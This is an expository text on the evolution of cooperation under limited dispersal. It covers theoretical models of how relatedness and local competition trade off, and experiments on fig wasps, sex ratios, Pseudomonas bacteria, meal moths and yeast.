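In *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, Lion and Gandon added empty sites to birth-death updating. Individuals occupy a large regular network and die at a constant rate, leaving their sites empty. An offspring lands on a neighbouring site, where it settles if the site is empty and may displace the occupant if it is not.

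On a full network, a cooperator's extra cooperating neighbour is worth b/k, and so is the defector's advantage of having that cooperator beside it, so the two cancel. With empty sites, a cooperator can also reproduce without displacing the defector it helps, so the defector's advantage counts only in part. Let a be the difference between how often a cooperator and a defector find a cooperator on a neighbouring site. For a rare cooperator, the condition becomes

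(b/k) × [(k − 1)a − γ] > c,

where γ is the weight of competition for occupied sites. On a full network a = 1/(k − 1) and γ = 1, so the bracket is zero. As sites empty, a falls slightly, because cooperators have fewer neighbours of any kind, but γ falls faster.

With k = 4, a lies between about 1/4 and 1/3. If a is 0.3 and 40 per cent of the sites around an average individual are empty, Lion and Gandon's approximation gives a γ of about 0.45, and cooperation is favoured only if b/c exceeds about 9. Under death-birth updating there is no γ term, and the threshold is about 4.4, slightly higher than the 4 of a full network. Empty sites therefore help cooperators under birth-death updating but slightly hinder them under death-birth updating. Lion and Gandon found the same pattern in simulations on a random network of 900 sites. They introduced a single altruist at three levels of crowding and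 compared its chance of taking over with that of a neutral mutant.

### Help that enlarges the group

In these models, the habitat determines how much room there is for growth. Platt and Bever argue in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation* that helping often creates this room. Many bacteria release substances that let the whole colony grow larger, for example by making iron available. Such help adds places rather than only redistributing a fixed number of them.

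Platt and Bever add this effect to Hamilton's rule. Let x be the amount by which an individual's own helping enlarges its group before dispersal, y the corresponding effect of its neighbours' helping, and g the effect of a larger group on an individual's fitness. With b and c measured at a constant group size, selection favours helping if

bR + g(x + yR) > c.

Suppose b = c = 1 and R = 0.5, so that helping fails under the simple rule. If x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, the growth term is 0.6g. The left side rises to 1.1 when g = 1, so helping spreads, but falls to −0.1 when g = −1, so helping still fails.

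The outcome therefore depends on the sign of g, which is negative if a larger group only means more crowding and positive if it can send out more offspring. Platt and Bever regard Taylor's patches, with their fixed number of breeding places, as a restrictive case, though they accept that some real cases resemble it, such as siblings in the same womb. The rule does not show how often g is positive in nature, so biologists would have to measure it for each species and each kind of help.

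### Leaving when a patch is crowded

In Taylor's patch model, every offspring stays at home with the same probability, however many others were born there. Kanwal and Gardner instead let individuals respond to crowding. Selection then favours a strategy in which the same number of offspring stay in every patch and the rest leave. If helping produces extra offspring, that many more leave, so competition at home does not increase.

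Let x now be the share of dispersing individuals that die on the way. Selection favours helping if

bR − x²(b − c) > c.

The x² term is the remaining loss, caused by deaths among the additional dispersers. With four breeders per patch and half of all dispersers dying, about 23 per cent of offspring leave and R is 0.58, which gives a b/c threshold of 2.3. If dispersal did not depend on crowding, the threshold would be 4, whatever share of dispersers died.

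If dispersal is completely safe, everyone leaves, the population mixes fully and the threshold returns to 4. Kanwal and Gardner therefore expect more altruism in species that disperse less, as Hamilton did. They checked this by simulating populations of 50,000 breeders in which both dispersal and altruism could evolve, using five patch sizes and five levels of risk. The simulated populations with less dispersal also had more scope for altruism.

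### Relatives that move together

Relatedness and competition balanced in the patch model because both depended on the same event, an individual's staying where it was born. If relatives disperse as a group, they can stay together and still compete with strangers. Biologists call this budding. Gardner and West (2006), in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*, described such life cycles with two quantities, relatedness within a group, R, and the scale of competition, A, which is the extent to which extra individuals on a patch intensify competition there. Kanwal and Gardner give the resulting condition as

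c/b < (R − AR)/(1 − AR).

If each individual stays at home with a fixed probability s, as in Taylor's model, A is s² and the right side is 1/N for a patch of N breeders. With budding, A can fall while R stays high.

Rodrigues and Taylor (2018), in *Ecological and demographic correlates of cooperation from individual to budding dispersal*, set out a life cycle in which this happens. The offspring on each patch form groups of N. A group either stays or moves to a random patch, and a single group wins all the breeding places there. Afterwards each individual moves alone to another patch with a small probability v, which keeps the groups from becoming clones. Relatedness is

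R = 1/[N − (N − 1)(1 − v)²],

which does not depend on how often groups move. If every patch is habitable and groups travel safely, A is again s², where s is now the probability that a group stays. With N = 4 and v = 0.1, R is 0.64 and the thresholds are:

| Share of groups that stay | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.8 |
| Nine-tenths | 4.0 |
| Nineteen-twentieths | 6.8 |

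With individual dispersal, the threshold would be 4 in every row. Budding lowers it only if groups move more often than individuals do on their own. If groups rarely move, they compete mainly with groups from the same patch while individual movement still reduces relatedness, so cooperation does worse than in Taylor's model.

Rodrigues and Taylor use this to explain why cooperation goes with immigration in some species, contrary to the common view that animals cooperate because they cannot leave home. Genetic studies of western gorillas, long-tailed tits and white-winged choughs, an Australian bird, found that immigrants were often close relatives. The model also predicts that a more dangerous journey generally reduces cooperation, because fewer outside groups arrive and relatives compete more. In Kanwal and Gardner's model, where individuals leave singly in response to crowding, a more dangerous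 journey has the opposite effect. In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) found experimentally that budding can favour cooperation.

### Pollen and seeds that travel differently

Taylor's result for plants extends to sexual reproduction if pollen and ovules, the female cells that become seeds, disperse in the same way. If they disperse differently, help to neighbours affects the outcome again. Two plants can be related through the pollen parent of one and the ovule parent of the other, so relatedness depends on combinations of the two dispersal patterns. But pollen competes only with pollen and ovules only with ovules, so competition does not include these mixed combinations and no longer matches relatedness.

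Taylor modelled a row of plants whose ovules stay in place while pollen either stays or moves one site left or right. If nearly all the pollen moves, selection favours helping an immediate neighbour, provided the cost is small enough. If nearly all of it stays, the same help harms the helper's type even when it costs nothing. Helping a plant two or more sites away always harms the helper's type.

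The same reasoning applies to animals whose sons and daughters disperse differently, if both members of a mated pair influence the behaviour equally. This difference can therefore favour either helping or harming, and Taylor could not say which would be more common. The prediction is clearer for siblings that help one another before they disperse. If sons travel further than daughters, brothers compete less later, so selection favours altruism more strongly between brothers than between sisters.

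### Births and deaths in different places

Under both birth-death and death-birth updating, each newborn takes a site next to its parent's. Suppose instead that on a ring a parent is chosen from all players by fecundity, a random player dies, and each player between them shifts one site to make room for the newborn. The descendants of one cooperator still form a single block, but a birth deep inside the block now lengthens it whenever a defector dies.

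The odds that the block grows rather than shrinks now depend on the average fecundity of all cooperators and all defectors, instead of on the players at the border. For a block of m cooperators among N players, the difference in average payoff is

b[1 − 1/m − 1/(N − m)] − c.

With five cooperators on the ring of ten, b = 5 and c = 1, this gap is +2, whereas the gap at the border was −1. The total score over all nine lengths is 7.7, compared with −14 under birth-death updating and 7 under death-birth updating. On a ring of 100 players, cooperation needs b/c above 1.12, compared with 2.04 under death-birth updating. In Grafen and Archetti's terms, a gift causes losses across the whole population, far outside the circle where they would balance.

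On a two-dimensional lattice, moving a line of players along by one site breaks up clusters of cooperators. Renton and Page (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, avoided this problem by simulating an epithelium, a sheet of cells such as the skin or the lining of the gut, in which cells push one another aside. These cells can cooperate by releasing growth factors that also benefit their neighbours, which matters for tumour growth.

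Renton and Page modelled a tissue of 100 cells, each represented by a point on a surface with wrapped edges. Each cell has six neighbours on average, and spring-like forces act between neighbours. At each update, a cell chosen from the whole tissue by fecundity divides, and another chosen at random dies and is removed. The two daughter cells move apart over about an hour, and the cells around them rearrange. Renton and Page let the tissue settle, turned one defector into a cooperator and followed its descendants until one type had taken over. They used averaged payoffs and δ = 0.025, and defined the threshold as the b/c at which the cooperator did as well as a neutral mutant.

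| Arrangement of cells | Where births and deaths happen | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lattice with six neighbours | Side by side, birth-death | None |
| Fixed lattice with six neighbours | Side by side, death-birth | 6.7 |
| Moving tissue | Side by side, death-birth | 7.3 |
| Moving tissue | Anywhere in the tissue | 2.8 |

The number of cooperators tends to rise in this tissue whenever cooperators earn more than the population average. If half the cells cooperate, b = 3 and c = 1, this happens when, on average, more than two-thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate. A clump of descendants can reach that share, and births inside the clump now add to the number of cooperators.

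Unlike cells on the lattice, cells in the tissue can move, and their births and deaths happen in separate places. Renton and Page tested these differences separately. When they let neighbouring cells on the fixed lattice swap places at random, cooperators did worse. When they required births and deaths in the moving tissue to be side by side, the threshold rose from 2.8 to 7.3. Cooperators therefore do better in the tissue because births and deaths are separated, and movement probably hinders them.

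Completely separating birth from death is also unrealistic. In a real epithelium, crowding can push cells out and low density can cause cells to divide, so a birth makes a nearby death somewhat more likely, and a death makes a nearby birth somewhat more likely. Cooperation in a real tissue should therefore face more local competition than in this simulation. Renton and Page suggest making division and death depend on density, which would show how much of the advantage remains.

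### Offspring that differ from their parents

The earlier derivations assumed mutation was so rare that it dropped out of the comparison. Suppose instead that one newborn in ten is assigned to be a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Neither type then takes over permanently, so selection favours cooperation if it raises the average share of cooperators above one half.

On the ring of ten under birth-death updating, the probability that a helper and its neighbour share a type by descent, with no mutation in between, is 0.64. Only nine in ten of the neighbour's extra offspring copy its type, which reduces this to 0.57. The adults that those offspring displace have an average probability of 0.71 of sharing the helper's type in this way. The extra births at the neighbour's site also mean slightly fewer births, and so fewer mutations, elsewhere, which returns 0.04. In total, each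 unit of benefit contributes −0.09. Each unit of cost contributes −0.31 by the same calculation, so the result has the sign of

−c − 0.30b.

With rare mutation it was −c − 0.11b, and in an unstructured population of ten it remains −c − 0.11b at any mutation rate. The ring is therefore worse for cooperation than no structure. It also makes spite easier to evolve, because selection now favours harming a neighbour if the harm is more than about 3.4 times the cost, instead of 9 times.

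When mutation is more frequent, the effect of help also depends on who receives it. With rare mutation, helping the player on the opposite side of the ring was as harmful as helping a neighbour. When one newborn in ten has a random type, helping the opposite player has almost no effect, while helping a neighbour does the most harm. The recipient's offspring often fail to inherit its type, but the adults they displace are certain to be lost, and this loss is larger when the recipient is a closer relative.

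Frequent mutation has a similar effect in Taylor's patch model. Let f be the probability that an offspring copies its mother. Two females on a patch are related only if neither moved and both copied their mothers, so relatedness between neighbours contains the factor f²s². Competition still depends on s² alone, since mutants compete for places just like anyone else. Working through the account again gives the condition

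b/c > N + (N − 1)(1 − f²)s²/(1 − s²).

When inheritance is faithful (f = 1), the threshold is N, regardless of how many offspring stay in their patch. When inheritance is imperfect, limited dispersal raises the threshold and makes altruism harder to evolve. With four females per patch and f = 0.9, for example, the threshold is 4 if all offspring leave, 4.2 if half stay and 6.4 if nine-tenths stay.

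Rodrigues and Taylor point out that mutation and individual movement are equivalent in their budding model, because both introduce differences into otherwise uniform groups. In that model individuals move after the groups have competed, so their movement lowers relatedness without easing competition. In Taylor's model individuals move before competing, so their movement lowers relatedness and also eases competition.

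### Competition between groups

The last assumption is that all selection takes place within one population. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, consider many large groups in which defectors increase relative to cooperators. The groups also compete, and one with a higher average payoff is more likely to replace another with a copy of itself.

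Let λ be the strength of competition between groups relative to selection within them. The outcome also depends on a number θ, which is larger if fewer groups start out with nearly everyone cooperating. It is 1 if every share of cooperators is equally common at the start. If groups are unstructured, cooperation persists when

b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

If the members of each group sit on a regular graph with birth-death updating, the condition is

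b/c > 1 + kθ/[(k − 2)λ].

With k = 4 and θ = λ, the threshold rises from 2 in unstructured groups to 3 on the graph. For given b and c, competition between groups has to be k/(k − 2) times as strong on the graph, or twice as strong with four neighbours. The graph also lowers the average payoff. With b = 5, c = 1 and θ = λ, the average settles at 3 in unstructured groups and at 2 on the graph, compared with 4 if everyone cooperated.

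The extra factor comes from the replicator equation on graphs. Its modified payoff table raises a cooperator's disadvantage from c to ck/(k − 2) but leaves the payoff of an all-cooperator group at b − c. Defectors therefore gain more within each group, and all-cooperator groups get no added advantage over other groups to offset this.

However, this comparison depends on how one measures time, because the changed payoff table gives the direction of selection but not its overall speed. As described earlier, when payoffs are averaged over four neighbours, cooperators on the graph decline only two-thirds as fast per birth as in an unstructured group. If competition between groups runs at the same rate per birth in both cases, the threshold with k = 4 and θ = λ is 1.67 rather than 3, which is below the threshold of 2 for unstructured groups. Cooney and colleagues' result holds if λ is instead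 the same relative to the strength of selection in the changed table. Which comparison applies to real groups depends on how quickly groups replace one another compared with how quickly their members do.

Under death-birth updating, the formula gives a threshold of 1.86 for the same values, and the graph helps only if k is greater than 2λ/θ. Strong competition between groups therefore favours larger neighbourhoods than selection within a single group does.

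### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Change | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The habitat cannot hold more individuals | Sites are elastic | Help to others counts e times its value under Hamilton's simple rule |
| Every site is full | Some sites are empty under birth-death updating | Can succeed; threshold of about 9 with k = 4 and 40% of nearby sites empty |
| Helping leaves group size unchanged | Helping enlarges the group | Helps if larger groups raise their members' fitness |
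| Dispersal ignores crowding | Offspring leave crowded patches | Threshold falls from 4 to 2.3 with four breeders per patch and half of dispersers dying |
| Offspring disperse singly | Relatives disperse in groups | Helps if groups move more often than individuals do alone |
| Both sexes disperse alike | Dispersal differs by sex | Can favour either help or harm to neighbours |
| Newborns take sites next to their parents | Deaths happen anywhere | Threshold of 2.8 in the simulated epithelium |
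| Offspring copy their parents | One newborn in ten has a random type | Does worse on a ring than in an unstructured population |
| Selection acts within one population | Groups also compete | Can persist; birth-death updating raises the threshold from 2 to 3 with k = 4 and θ = λ, on Cooney and colleagues' measure of λ |

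## Experiments on competition between relatives

No organism follows birth-death updating exactly, so experiments on living populations can test the reasoning about relatedness and local competition behind the score for a regular graph, but cannot test the score directly. An experiment can show that local competition weakens the effect of relatedness just by varying how local the competition is. To show that the two effects of limited dispersal cancel exactly, an experiment has to change dispersal and find that the condition for helping stays the same.

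Many of these studies use the scale of competition, A, which appeared earlier in the condition for budding. Rearranged, that condition is that selection favours helping if the following sum is positive:

bR − A(b − c)R − c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, R must exceed 0.2 if relatives don't compete at all (A = 0), 0.33 if half of the competition is local, and 0.71 if nine-tenths is local. If all competition is local (A = 1), the sum becomes −c(1 − R), which no longer includes the benefit b, and no value of R can make it positive.

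### Fights between male fig wasps

Fig wasps grow up inside figs. In many species the males have no wings and mate with the females in their own fruit before the females fly away, so all competition for mates is local. Males of some species have armoured bodies and huge mandibles that can sever a rival's legs or head, while males of other species don't fight. The number of mothers that lay eggs in one fruit also varies between species, so the males in a fruit are more closely related in some species than in others. Hamilton had suggested that males should fight less in species where they are more closely related.

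In 2001 Stuart West and four colleagues tested this with 25 wasp species from seven species of Malaysian fig. They scored each male's injuries on a scale from 0 to 8, with half a point for a lost antenna and 8 for a lost head. The species averages ranged from 0.05 to 5.5. The team estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, because mothers produce a smaller share of sons when fewer of them lay eggs in the same fruit.

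Closely related species tend to fight in similar ways, so the team made 16 independent comparisons between branches of the wasps' family tree instead of treating each species as a separate piece of evidence. In the table, P is the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong by chance.

| Measure of fighting | Variation explained by relatedness | Variation explained by number of females per fruit |
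|---|---|---|
| Average injury | 6% (P = 0.33) | 28% (P = 0.03) |
| Share of males severely injured | Under 1% (P = 0.84) | 17% (P = 0.10) |

Males fought less in species with more females per fruit, where each mating matters less, but not in species where the males were more closely related. The link between severe injuries and the number of females was significant (P = 0.047) only when the team left out comparisons among pollinating species, whose males did not fight.

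West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* why cancellation predicts no link between fighting and relatedness. Suppose a male spares a brother, who then mates with three more females. The fruit contains a fixed number of females, so the other males lose three matings between them. On average, he is as closely related to those males as to the brother he spared. If he loses some of the matings himself, he does even worse. Sparing a rival therefore brings no net gain through relatives, whether the males are brothers or strangers.

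The result fits this prediction, but a study of this size could easily miss a weak effect. With 16 comparisons, relatedness would have to explain about 23 per cent of the variation to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Errors in estimating relatedness from sex ratios would also make a real link harder to find.

In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues (2015) used nine genetic markers to identify brothers in three species of *Sycoscapter*, a genus with lethal fights. Few figs contained brothers, probably because a mother usually lays only one son in each fig. Every fight they observed was between unrelated males, and about a fifth were between males of different species. Violent fighting in these wasps is therefore not evidence that competition has overcome relatedness.

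Brothers fight in some other species, so the findings on *Sycoscapter* do not explain every case. Among pollinating fig wasps, where males in the same fruit are often brothers, fighting has evolved at least four times. Nelson and Greeff find this surprising because mothers in these species produce few sons, which already reduces competition between brothers.

Experiments within a species are harder to interpret. *Individual sex ratios and offspring emergence patterns* reports that in one parasitoid wasp, males that emerged earlier killed almost all the later ones in one-on-one contests, whether or not the two were siblings. This could be because relatedness and competition cancel, or because males cannot recognise their brothers. The comparison between fig wasp species avoids this problem, because selection can adjust a species' usual level of fighting to the average relatedness of its males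 even if males cannot recognise kin.

### Sex ratios

Sex ratios provide stronger evidence that the scale of competition matters. Suppose N mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a patch, their offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave. Sons then compete entirely with males from the same patch, while daughters compete with females from everywhere. A mother who produces fewer sons leaves more matings for the other mothers' sons, so a female-biased brood is a form of help. Theory predicts that the share of sons will be

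(N − 1)/2N,

which is 25 per cent for two mothers, 37.5 per cent for four, and nearly half for a large number. A single mother should produce just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

According to West and colleagues, insects, mites, spiders and parasitic protozoa that mate in this way have female-biased broods, and the bias weakens as the number of mothers rises. In species whose males can also leave to mate elsewhere, competition between males is less local, and sex ratios are less biased than in other species with the same number of mothers per patch. Both relatedness and the scale of competition therefore affect a social trait in the predicted direction.

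Exact cancellation also arises in sex-ratio theory. If daughters stay closer to home, the mothers on a patch become more closely related, which favours fewer sons. But related daughters then compete for breeding places, which favours more sons. In the simplest model the two effects balance, so the sex ratio does not depend on how far females disperse. West and colleagues suggest testing this by letting populations of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* evolve at different dispersal rates. The evidence for female-biased broods comes mostly from species whose daughters disperse widely, so it does not test this balance.

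### Bacteria that share an iron-gathering molecule

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling varied relatedness and local competition separately in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When iron is scarce, these bacteria release pyoverdin, a molecule that binds iron and makes it available to any cell nearby. Cells that make pyoverdin form green colonies, while mutants that don't make it form white ones, so the experimenters could count cooperators and defectors by colour.

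They first checked that pyoverdin is costly to make and benefits others. When iron was plentiful, the mutants grew faster than the producers. When iron was scarce, cultures containing producers reached higher densities than cultures without them, and mutants grew better beside producers than alone. Microbiologists have since argued about whether pyoverdin production is generally a social trait, but these measurements show that it was one in this experiment.

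Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and mutants. A single clone founded each tube in the high-relatedness treatment, and two clones did in the low-relatedness treatment. The experimenters made competition global by mixing all 12 cultures and drawing the founders of the next round from the mixture, so tubes with more growth contributed more. They made it local by taking the same number of colonies from every tube, however well its bacteria had grown. Each combination of relatedness and competition had four replicate populations. The experiment ran for six rounds of 24 hours, or about 42 bacterial generations.

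| Founders of each tube | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| One clone | Cooperators increased | No significant change |
| Two clones | Cooperators decreased | Cooperators decreased |

Cooperators did better when relatedness was high and when competition was global. Relatedness had less effect when competition was local (P = 0.019 for this interaction). Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction together explained 94 per cent of the variation in the final share of cooperators.

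When competition is fully local, the sum is −c(1 − R), which explains the right-hand column. With one clone in each tube, R is 1 and the sum is zero, so neither type has an advantage. With two randomly chosen clones, R is 1/2 and the sum is −c/2. The benefit does not appear in the sum, so the cooperators decline because of their cost.

However, part of this agreement follows from the design. If every tube contains only one type and all tubes contribute equally, the share of cooperators can change only through sampling error, whatever the bacteria do. The experimenters imposed fully local competition, so the experiment shows the effect of such competition but not whether limited dispersal would produce exactly enough of it to cancel the benefit of relatedness.

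Local competition should have the opposite effect on spite. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested this with a similar design in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Their producers released a toxin that kills a sensitive strain but not other producers. Producers did better when competition was local and when two clones instead of one founded each tube. With only one clone per tube, the toxin never reaches a sensitive cell, so producers lose fitness by making it and gain nothing.

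In their model, each tube starts with two randomly chosen founders, and the toxin reduces a victim's growth by h and its producer's growth by c. If all competition is local, selection favours producers whenever h is greater than c. If it is global, h must be greater than 2c when half the population are producers, and greater than 100c when only 1 per cent are. These bacteria harm only cells that lack the toxin gene, whereas spite can spread under birth-death updating without such discrimination, so the experiment supports the general effect of local competition but not the formula for spite on a graph.

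### Limited dispersal and dispersal in groups

Kümmerli and colleagues, again using iron-gathering in *P. aeruginosa*, came closest to testing exact cancellation because they varied the pattern of dispersal itself. Dispersal in groups favoured cooperation, but limited dispersal did not, because it increased competition between relatives as well as relatedness. They interpret the result for limited dispersal as support for Taylor's exact cancellation.

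Their result is consistent with either exact or partial cancellation. With four females per patch and nine-tenths of the offspring staying at home, the threshold for b/c was 4 in Taylor's model, where the cancellation is exact, and 2.7 in the earlier example, where a few mothers had most of the offspring and the cancellation was partial. At b/c = 2, cooperation would fail in both cases despite limited dispersal. An experiment with b/c = 3 could distinguish them, because cooperators would increase only if the cancellation were partial.

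A stronger test of whether the cancellation is exact would vary b/c at several dispersal rates and find the value at which cooperators switch from declining to increasing. If that value were the same at every dispersal rate, the cancellation would be exact to within measurement error. Comparing how fast cooperators decline would not be enough, because limited dispersal slows their decline even when the cancellation is exact.

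Founding each new population with only a few cells can also raise relatedness without reducing dispersal. *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms* reports that such bottlenecks favour cooperation. Like the results on dispersal in groups, this suggests that relatedness can favour cooperation in bacteria, as Hamilton expected, when competition between relatives does not rise with it.

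### Experiments in which local interaction reduced selfishness

In *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*, Boots, Childs and colleagues (2021) found that limited movement did affect a social trait. They studied cannibalism in larvae of the Indian meal moth, which live inside their food. They varied the amount of glycerol in the food to make it harder or easier for larvae to move, without noticeably affecting their growth. Larvae moved less than half as far in the stiffest food as in the softest.

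The researchers kept three populations at each of five levels of food stiffness for 40 weeks, or about ten generations, starting each with 30 larvae. They then raised descendants of all 15 populations on the same standard food, so that any remaining differences would be inherited. They tested 25 pairs of larvae from each population, recording how often one ate the other within four hours. Cannibalism was less common in populations that had evolved in stiffer food (P = 0.01).

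If relatedness and competition had cancelled exactly, food stiffness should have made no difference. Boots and colleagues attribute the result to elasticity, or room for extra local growth. It may also be that stiff food slowed the larvae but not the adult moths. If the adults moved around the box before laying eggs, siblings met as larvae but their offspring competed more widely. In Taylor's model, selection already favours help at that stage, just before individuals disperse.

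The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak. Leaving out any one of the five levels made the relationship statistically insignificant, although its slope stayed similar. The statistical model that Boots and colleagues describe has no term for chance differences between populations, which could be considerable after ten generations from 30 founders. Population density was lower in the stiffest food, which could have changed how much a larva gained from cannibalism. The researchers did not measure relatedness or the scale of competition, so the experiment cannot show which changed more.

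The role of room for growth is easier to see in yeast. *A continuous ideal free distribution approach* describes an experiment by Datta and colleagues in which yeast spread along a row of wells. Cooperators broke down sucrose into sugars that all the cells could use, and defectors relied on the cooperators for food. Cooperation persisted because cooperators advanced into new wells faster than defectors, which could not establish themselves until enough cooperators had arrived.
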